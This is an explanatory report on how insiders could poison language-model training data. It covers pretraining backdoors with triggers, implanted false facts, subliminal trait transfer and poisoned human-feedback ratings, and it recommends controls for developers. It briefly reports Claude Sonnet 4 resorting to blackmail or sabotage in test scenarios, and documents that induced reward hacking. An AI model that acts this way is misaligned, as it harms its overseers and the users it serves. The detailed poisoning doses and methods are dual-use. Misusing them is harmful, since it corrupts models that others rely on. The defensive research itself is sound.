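Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders "moderately likely" to attack the integrity of an AI system. They reason that the threat of prosecution deters insiders, but that legitimate access and knowledge of the systems make an insider's attack more likely to work. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers. The two categories overlap, because a state can recruit an employee.

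Banerjee and Aarne attach no percentage or time period to "moderately likely", and they use the same words for terrorist organisations, which they expect to succeed less often than states. The rating is a reasonable argument for including insiders in a security plan, but a developer can't use it to decide how much to spend on guarding against them. It is also mainly about backdoors and hidden loyalties in the most advanced models, so it is little help in estimating how often a labeller enters a false date.

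The legal deterrent may also be weaker than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne say US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has decided whether it covers an employee who corrupts a model through authorized access. A developer can reduce the doubt by stating in contracts and access policies exactly which changes to data each person may make.

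Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, is more about how severe data poisoning could be than how often it happens. Its author counts company employees among the possible attackers but thinks poisoning could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. At that point, a model with a hidden loyalty could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. The author considered such systems much more capable than the ones that existed then, and thought that tests of a model's behaviour could probably still catch a secret loyalty. None of this makes smaller attacks unlikely, and a wrong drug dose in a hospital's knowledge base could injure a patient without any advance in AI.

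The author also suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with an altered one. If so, an insider may find it much easier to swap the model than to poison its data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of a model and checking it at every stage of development, which would make a swap harder. A determined insider might then target the training data instead, so developers should start keeping stricter records of data changes at the same time.

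## How much false text does it take to change a pretrained model?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. The backdoored models wrote normally until a trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text of each.

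Gibberish is of limited use to an attacker, but it is easy to measure. The team had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the resulting text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and the models with 250 poisoned documents in their training data finished training with rises of over 200. The team ran each set-up three times from different random starting points, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. They didn't test any number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250 in these runs, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

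### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers had mostly described poisoning as a percentage of the training text. In a 2024 study that Souly and colleagues build on, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker would need more documents to make up the same percentage. On this view, larger models should be harder to poison.

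The new results are much less reassuring. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The two ways of counting give very different numbers for Olmo 3. At the average document length in the experiment, 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be about 3.5 million documents. An insider would need a huge import to add that many, but 250 would be easy to overlook in an ordinary one. However, 250 might not work on Olmo 3, whose dataset is about 23 times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

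Smaller tests gave similar results. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The same was true in post-training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of data often comes from outside contractors and that an attacker might become one, although they say there is less research on how practical this would be.

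A developer should therefore require every document in the final training files to match a record from the crawl or from an approved import, rather than tolerate a set percentage of unexplained documents. Software can check for these matches. Tolerating even 0.01% of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated pages would let in 970,000 unexplained pages. Reading a random sample is also very unlikely to find any of 250 bad documents in a collection that large.

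This check is aimed particularly at insiders. An outsider can't be sure that a planted page will reach training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much planted web text survives crawling and filtering, which earlier studies had largely ignored. Someone who can add documents to the collection after filtering doesn't face that uncertainty. But those documents will have no matching record in the filter's output unless the same person can edit that output too, so a different team should keep it.

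### Does clean post-training remove a backdoor?

When Souly and colleagues kept training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied between runs. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues had found that a gibberish backdoor persisted, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters and were trained on relatively little text for their size.

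In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer to run, training it first on example answers, then on preference data, and finally with reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish.

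A backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens survived clean post-training. In the strongest setting tested, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's figure was only 30.2% straight after pretraining, probably because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. It rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and was 92.7% after the last. A developer that tests for a backdoor only before post-training could therefore underestimate it.

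These figures are averages of three runs that differed a great deal, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Results varied even more between settings. At the same 0.1% rate, the largest model averaged 92.7%, 10.5%, 3.2% and 0.0% in the four settings tested. Knowing how much of a dataset is poisoned is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do.

### One attempt against 32

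A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless command one time and the attacker's command another time. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times. Their headline figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command, which was 92.7% for the largest model in the strongest setting. For the same model and setting, the command appeared in 50.9% of all responses, which is the chance of success on a single attempt.

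Both figures are correct. A user who makes one request faces roughly the single-attempt risk. A company whose agent handles thousands of requests should pay more attention to the other figure, because the attacker needs only one success.

In one run of a weaker setting, 3.96% of all responses contained the command. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.9604^32), but only 20.0% did. The failures were concentrated in certain prompts, so a tester needs to vary the prompts as well as repeat them.

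Neither measure helps a tester who doesn't know the trigger. On an ordinary test of command writing, the post-trained models never issued the attacker's command and were about as accurate as unpoisoned models.

### What happens at lower doses

The abstract of the paper by Hu and colleagues mentions a success rate of about 92% and a backdoor that persists at a 0.0005% poisoning rate in the same sentence, but the two results come from different settings. The researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.01% and 0.0005% only in a weaker setting, so the fair baseline for those runs is 20.0%. The table shows these runs after post-training. The document count in the first row is estimated from the average document length in the other two rows.

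| Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned documents | Success on a single attempt | Success at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 3.96% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.07% | 1.4% |

Cutting the poison to a tenth nearly eliminated the effect. The lowest dose succeeded on 14 of 1,000 test prompts and the middle dose on 8, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance because each row is a single run. In another single run, 50,000 documents in a smaller dataset gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 20.8%, so it would be unwise to fit a curve to these results.

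The researchers also tried 250 documents, the number that had worked for gibberish. An appendix lists five such runs, covering all three model sizes. In all five, the success rate was 0.0% after every stage of post-training.

This result is compatible with Souly and colleagues' because the experiments differ. Hu and colleagues tested for an exact command, which is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and they tested finished agents. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier paper, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. The zeros show that 250 documents aren't always enough, but not that post-training removed the backdoor, because 250 documents may never have taught it. Hu and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence that poisoning survives post-training, although Souly and colleagues say they didn't test this.

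Since no developer can guarantee a clean dataset, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the finished agent can do. It can run in an isolated environment with few permissions, and a person can approve risky commands. These limits work whatever the trigger is, but they don't stop a chatbot from giving the wrong date.

### A false fact has competition

A trigger is usually something that clean text rarely contains, or at least never pairs with the attacker's chosen behaviour. The poisoned documents are then the only examples of what should follow the trigger, and adding more clean text doesn't contradict them. A false fact, such as a claim that the Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in 1499, is different because every page that gives the correct date of 1494 trains the model against it.

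As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model's chance of giving the wrong year equals the share of relevant pages that contain it. If 250 pages contain the wrong year, 1499, and 9,750 contain the correct one, 1494, the chance is 2.5%. If the developer doubles the rest of the dataset, there will be 19,500 correct pages and the chance will fall to about 1.3%. With a backdoor, all 250 pages that contain the trigger train the model to behave the same way, however much the rest of the dataset grows.

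This calculation is simplified. Wording and context also affect what a real model learns, and some pages may have more influence than others. Still, it suggests that a fixed number of false pages is much less likely to be enough to change a well-documented fact, and that developers should worry more about facts that few pages state. Before training, a developer can list the facts where an error could do serious harm and search the finished dataset for both the correct and incorrect versions. Repeating the search after each change to the filters would also show whether someone had removed correct pages.

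### Medical misinformation

In the best-known test of false facts, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), from the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarizes the study. In one experiment, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

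That is a small dose, and the result is notable because the training data presumably also contained a lot of accurate writing about vaccines. But a 4.8% rise in harmful answers is very different from a backdoor that works nearly every time. It also doesn't show how many answers were harmful, since that depends on how common harmful answers were before the poisoning. The study is good evidence that a little misinformation can make a medical model somewhat worse, but weaker evidence that 2,000 articles could reliably make a model give a particular wrong answer.

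The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the health system where one of the researchers, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, works. Oermann's team proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A hospital would also need to know how often the check flags correct advice. Whoever maintains the database could introduce false information there too, so changes to it also need a second reviewer.

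### Newer tests of false facts

Most of the newer experiments give additional training to a finished model, which is far cheaper than pretraining one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, made true and false statements compete directly. They chose 52 subjects and trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts that stated either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. When 10% of the texts were false, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At half false the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match its own results at 50%.)

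This result seems roughly consistent with the page-counting calculation, since the models mostly kept the right answer when true statements outnumbered false ones. But raising the share of false statements also raised their number, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number mattered. The training texts also dealt only with the chosen facts, whereas a real dataset would also contain billions of unrelated pages.

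It may also be easier to get a model to state a falsehood than to reason from it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries' capitals, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models also played a guessing game that they had not trained on. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for matched models trained on true statements.

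The false training also caused other mistakes in the game. One of Google's Gemma models picked the right capital 88.1% of the time after true training and 61.7% after false training. False capitals accounted for less than half of that drop, and inconsistent answers often led the rule to a third city. An investigator who looked only for the planted falsehood would miss most of these mistakes.

A model can answer a direct question about a fact correctly even when false training data has changed how it uses that fact. With 500 false statements per fact, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 in which the larger model did. So a tester should ask questions that depend on the fact and compare the answers with those of a model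 trained without the suspect data.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires they believed were deliberately lit. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of its additional training text. Afterward, 15 of the model's 36 accounts of the fires included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim did not mention arson.

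General benchmarks were again little help in detecting the false text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower than its truthfully trained counterpart, a difference that could be chance. Both scored about four points below the original model, so a developer who noticed the drop would probably attribute it to the extra training.

Other studies use model-written documents to teach a false fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found little gain beyond 100 documents per fact, and the belief rate was only 0.32 at 500. These figures are not directly comparable, and the number of documents needed depends on what counts as success.

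### What about the largest models?

None of these experiments poisoned a frontier model's pretraining data. Souly and colleagues trained models on up to 260 billion tokens, and Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size in their main experiments. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but didn't have enough computing power to confirm this. They also don't know how midtraining, which many developers now use, would affect a backdoor.

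The gap in the evidence is wider for false facts. None of the results above shows what happens when the number of false pages stays the same and the number of true pages grows, as it normally would in a larger dataset. They also don't trace a single false fact from a frontier model's pretraining through to the finished assistant. This evidence is therefore not enough to determine how many false pages it would take to make a commercial chatbot date the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1499.

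A developer could start to measure this by training small models on harmless invented facts, varying the number of true and false pages separately, and testing each model before and after post-training. If the number of false pages needed to change a model's answers rose in proportion to the number of true ones, large datasets would offer some protection for well-known facts. People would still need to check obscure facts, such as the correct dose of a rarely used drug.

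## What can a person who builds synthetic data change?

A person who builds synthetic data can change thousands of training examples with one edit, and reading the examples won't always reveal what changed. The best evidence comes from researchers who implant false facts in models.

### One edit, many examples

The builder starts with source material, such as encyclopedia passages or a list of facts. She writes a prompt, perhaps asking for ten quiz questions on each passage, then chooses a model and runs it. A filter discards outputs that are badly formatted, repetitive or off topic. The rest become the training set.

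An error in the instructions can spread further than one in a single source passage, as with the Olmo 3 maths problems, and an error in the generating model can spread further still. If the model has learned that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates to 1499, the wrong year can appear in any dataset it generates, including datasets built by colleagues who never saw the instructions.

A filter can make this worse. If it checks outputs against the builder's own list of facts, and that list has the wrong year, 1499, it will remove the examples in which the model gave the correct year. Someone other than the builder should choose the filter's reference.

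Checking a sample of the finished examples is a weak defence. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's one million examples mention the treaty, always with the wrong year. A reviewer who reads 500 examples at random has about a 61% chance of seeing none of the 1,000 (0.999 to the power of 500). If she sees one, she still has to notice that the year is wrong.

### Instructions that the training files leave out

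The finished dataset may not contain the instructions that shaped it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional test scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used synthetic data to reduce this behavior.

The team first generated about 10,000 conversations set in similar scenarios, kept only those in which the model behaved acceptably, and trained on them. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. They then generated conversations with extra instructions in the prompt, deleted those instructions before training, and again kept only those with acceptable behaviour. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

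A reviewer who checked both datasets for misconduct would have passed both. A careful reader might have noticed that the second contained more reasoning about ethics, but the text that caused this difference was no longer there.

Another of Anthropic's datasets consisted of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles for the model. Without that step, the rate of misconduct after training was 19%, which the team reports was 19 times higher than with the step. The team was trying to improve the model, but anyone with permission to change the rewriting step could affect the whole dataset. A developer should log which steps ran, and compare small models trained with and without any change to a step before accepting it.

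A document can also affect a model's behaviour without demonstrating it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in scoring but gave no examples of it. Training on these documents could increase or decrease the behaviour. Reviewers therefore need to check a dataset's statements about the model as well as its examples of the model's behaviour.

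### Implanting a false fact on purpose

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers use a model to write documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that treat a chosen claim as true, and then train a model further on them. Safety researchers use this to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular false belief, for example that nobody is testing it. A developer may therefore have good reasons to keep datasets of deliberate falsehoods. It should label them clearly and store them where the software that assembles production training data can't read them.

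*Believe It or Not* tested how deeply such claims take hold. In its main experiments, the researchers taught 24 false claims to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one claim at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers tested how deeply the model believed the claim. They checked whether it used the claim in related reasoning by setting tasks such as writing a recipe page or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. They checked whether the belief survived a challenge by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text containing the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

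The third measure used the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using those numbers. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false, except for the most implausible claims.

The researchers then built a stricter probe. They taught a smaller Llama model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained the probe on examples of both to tell the two apart. They always tested it on a subject left out of its training.

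| Kind of false claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No, for every claim tested |
| A conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | For two claims out of five |
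| A technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Generally |
| A claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Generally |

Plausible claims were the hardest to dislodge. In a separate test on six claims, having a reasoning model from the Qwen family reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering did not consistently reduce its belief in them. One answer described 350°F as common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

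Training on the most implausible claims gave inconsistent results. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester should therefore ask the model to criticise a claim as well as use it. If the model stays confident when challenged, the tester shouldn't treat that as evidence that the claim is true.

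These results probably overstate what a single wrong date would do. The researchers gave each claim a detailed background story with supporting reasons, and every document was consistent with it. They also excluded answers that a separate judge model labeled ambiguous. The claims about recent events were easier to instill because the untrained model already treated many of them as plausible.

A wrong date for the Treaty of Tordesillas would be conceivable, like the golf example, but the correct date appears in far more sources. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would learn the wrong date. The team started with a finished chat model, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a developer continues training afterwards. Anthropic's work gives some reason to doubt that later training would remove the effect. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues got from synthetic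 documents persisted through reinforcement learning, although the later training also encouraged those changes in behaviour.

### A false fact in the prompt is easier to trace

A person can also give a model a false fact by writing it into the prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, models that received a claim this way used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* made a stricter comparison, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the false fact without citing the prompt. In one test, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Models trained on documents about a single fact presented it as their own knowledge much more often, and were more likely to stick to it when a user objected.

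The researchers also tried to combine the two methods. They trained one model on documents about many different facts, with each fact stated in a prompt before its document. They then put a new false fact in the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the method might work less well on other facts. The resulting beliefs also held up less well when challenged than those of models trained on a single fact.

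A further round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. The researchers warn that this may have taught the model not to mention its source without changing how firmly it believed the fact. A developer that relies on a model to report where its information came from should check whether training has discouraged such reports.

An investigator can trace a false fact more easily if it is in a prompt, because the model often mentions its source. Whoever maintains the prompt can then delete the line. A model that learned the fact from synthetic documents doesn't indicate where it came from, so the investigator needs the records of how those documents were made.

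Training on one false fact also made the models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while their scores on three standard exams hardly changed. A developer could easily add questions that test this ability and compare the answers before and after training on a new dataset. A drop in accuracy would be a reason to look more closely at the data, though it wouldn't identify the false fact.

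### Passing on a trait through unrelated data

The examples so far all contain relevant content that a person could read. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. They published the work in *Nature* the following year.

The experiment starts with a teacher, a model that researchers have given a trait such as a preference for pandas. The teacher generates unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the trait. They train a second model, the student, on what is left. They also train a control student on the same kind of material from a model without the trait. They then ask both students a neutral question, such as what their favourite animal is. In the original study, students picked up both animal preferences and misaligned behaviour, meaning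 behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. They found that the effect is real but varies a lot. Each student trained on 10,000 examples. In the most striking case, a Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred.

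The trait would be very hard to spot by reading the numbers. Even a classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell a teacher's number lists from the control lists scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More generally, some poisoned data has escaped content filters in research settings.

The trained students did show other signs of change. When asked for a favourite animal, Qwen students with an animal-loving teacher gave a proper answer only about half the time, compared with about 99% for the original model and the control. Developers should count strange and badly formed answers as well as wrong ones.

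### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models that had started with different parameters. Their mathematical explanation is that training a student model to imitate any of its teacher's outputs moves its parameters towards the teacher's, if both models started with the same parameters. This can give the student traits of the teacher that are not mentioned in the outputs.

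Later work suggests that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student shared a base model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

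Using a generator from a different model family is therefore a sensible precaution when the training data is ordinary text or numbers. It offers less assurance with a newer technique, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this technique passed a preference between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested, with no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. Because the training text may be harmless here, a developer needs to approve the teacher as well as review the text.

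Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the parameters, though in a model with only 160 million. Researchers have not settled on an explanation of how the effect works, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists four competing ones.

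Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without it. A developer that tests a model under a single system prompt could easily miss a trait, so it should include the training prompt among those it tests.

Testing for one suspected trait can also miss others, because a trait in the teacher model may change different traits in the student, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). Possible defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer of traits without harming performance on the intended task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method that reduced the transfer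 while keeping much of the intended improvement. Paraphrasing the data often failed to prevent the transfer.

The subliminal learning experiments are weaker evidence about false facts than the document experiments. The student models mostly acquired broad preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which are very different from a specific false fact, such as the wrong date for a treaty. An insider who wanted to plant that date would have little reason to expect number lists to do it. But the experiments do show that a dataset can pass on traits of the model that wrote it, even when the text looks harmless.

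### What the record should contain

Since reading samples isn't enough, the provenance record for synthetic data has to cover the generating process as well as the finished file.

| Part of the process | What to record | How a reviewer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The passage or fact behind each example, and its version | Compare important facts with an independent reference |
| Instructions | The full text, including anything removed before training, and who edited it | Read every change before the next run |
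| Generating model | The exact version, its base model, its system prompt and any additional training | Confirm that it matches the approved model |
| Filters and rewriting | The rules, the order of the steps and the examples discarded | Look for correct examples that the filter rejected |
| Finished dataset | A link from each example to all of the above | Find every example that shares a faulty source or instruction |

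The generation software should write this record automatically, because a builder who fills it in by hand can leave out a harmful change. The second person who reviews a change to the instructions needs to see the exact text the model received, because the program may add a line when it runs that isn't in the code repository's template.

The generating model deserves particular care because a short test may not reveal what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data too. A developer can do this for a model it trained itself, if it kept records of that data.

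A developer usually can't do so for a model it rents from another company, but it can still record the model's version, save the outputs and have an unrelated model generate a comparison set from the same sources and instructions. It can then train a small model on each set and compare the two models' answers to questions about important facts and to a broad range of other questions. A difference would not prove tampering, because any two generators write somewhat differently, but the developer would know which answers to investigate before using the data to train a larger model.

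## What can a labeller or reviewer change through ratings and corrections?

A labeller who only rates answers usually has little control over any single fact the model learns. Her influence grows if she supplies a large share of the ratings on a topic, or if her job also lets her correct answers or write prompts. A reviewer, who decides which ratings the developer keeps, can have more influence than any one labeller.

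### How ratings become behaviour

The usual formula linking a reward model's scores to raters' choices comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability that a rater picks A is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Conversely, if raters pick A with probability P, the difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

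Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in the year they give for the Treaty of Tordesillas. Honest raters choose the correct year (1494) 80% of the time, since some misread the question or don't know the date. The reward model learns to score the correct answer higher by ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39.

If someone reverses 5% of the ratings, the share favouring 1494 falls to 77% (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) and the difference to 1.21. If one person supplies 40% of the ratings and reverses them all, the share falls to 56% and the difference to 0.24.

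When developers train the assistant with these scores, a penalty discourages the assistant from moving too far from its starting point. If training reaches the ideal solution, it multiplies the odds of 1494 against 1499 by e^(difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the assistant starts out equally likely to give either year.

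| Share of ratings reversed | Ratings that favour 1494 | Difference in scores | Chance that the trained assistant gives 1494 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 5% | 77% | 1.21 | 92% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 62% |

Reversing 5% of the ratings has little effect. Reversing 40% removes most of the training's benefit, but the assistant still favours the correct year.

The effect of false ratings depends heavily on how accurate the assistant already is. If it already gives 1494 in 99% of its answers, even a difference of 0.24 makes it slightly more reliable. False ratings are therefore a bigger danger for facts that the assistant answers less reliably. This example is also simpler than a real reward model, which scores whole answers and applies what it learns on one topic to others.

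### Capping one rater's share

This arithmetic suggests that capping each rater's share of a topic is a strong control. The 40% example understates the need for a cap, because it assumes that the dishonest rater reverses whatever an honest rater would have entered, including mistakes. If she knows the date and always picks 1499, only 48% of the ratings favour 1494, and the false answer scores slightly higher.

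With a cap of 10%, the same behaviour would leave 72% of the ratings in favour of 1494, and the difference would be 0.94. The correct answer would stay ahead as long as honest raters chose it more than about 56% of the time.

A person is most likely to reach a 40% share on a specialist topic, where few labellers are qualified. Honest raters also make more mistakes on such topics, so developers need a cap for each topic as well as a project-wide one. In the earlier example of 50 comparisons about the treaty, a 10% cap would allow each person five, so the developer would need at least ten raters. If it has only three, the developer can ask all of them to rate every comparison, then check any disagreements against a reference work.

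The software that assigns the work can enforce the cap, and a count just before training can confirm that it held. The count should include only comparisons in which the two answers disagree about the facts, since a rating of two correct answers is about style. It should also group comparisons by person rather than by account, because one person may have several accounts. None of the experiments below tests a cap, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic.

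### The early experiments

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest labeller who wants to plant a backdoor. The labeller writes a prompt containing a secret trigger, then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr altered Anthropic's public dataset of roughly 42,500 comparisons and used it to train models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

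The reward model was easy to corrupt. After the researchers falsified 0.5% of the comparisons (212), the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of test pairs with the trigger, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

The backdoor appeared in the final assistant only when 5% of the comparisons were false, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. But 3% was enough if the false comparisons all dealt with one harmful topic, or if the assistant was trained on the reinforcement learning data twice.

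In the invented project with 500,000 comparisons, one labeller's 2,000 ratings make up 0.4%. That is close to the share that corrupted the reward model but less than a tenth of the share that changed the assistant. Rando and Tramèr say that 5% might be impractical for an attacker. They also assumed that the labeller wrote the prompts as well as rating the answers, and that nobody checked her work, which gave her more control than many labellers have. Anthropic had one person do both jobs when it collected the data, and Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting them between two people to make the process more robust.

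The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had even more control, and added new comparisons to two public datasets, amounting to 1% of one and 4.6% of the other. A language model wrote some of the answers in these comparisons to praise or criticise one of six subjects, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The attack used no trigger. The assistant then went through three rounds of training. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest.

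In 18 of 24 cases, the slanted mentions became more frequent with each round and reached at least 10% of answers, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. In ten of these 18, all involving praise, the assistant mentioned the subject favourably in at least 95% of its answers, which any tester would notice.

A labeller who rates other people's answers couldn't have written this material. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably succeed only if the assistant already mentioned the subject fairly often. An attacker trying to introduce a wrong date should face the same limit. In the paper, a reward model trained on clean data selected few of the slanted answers in the early rounds, so developers can reduce the risk by getting the example answers and the reward model's data from different sources.

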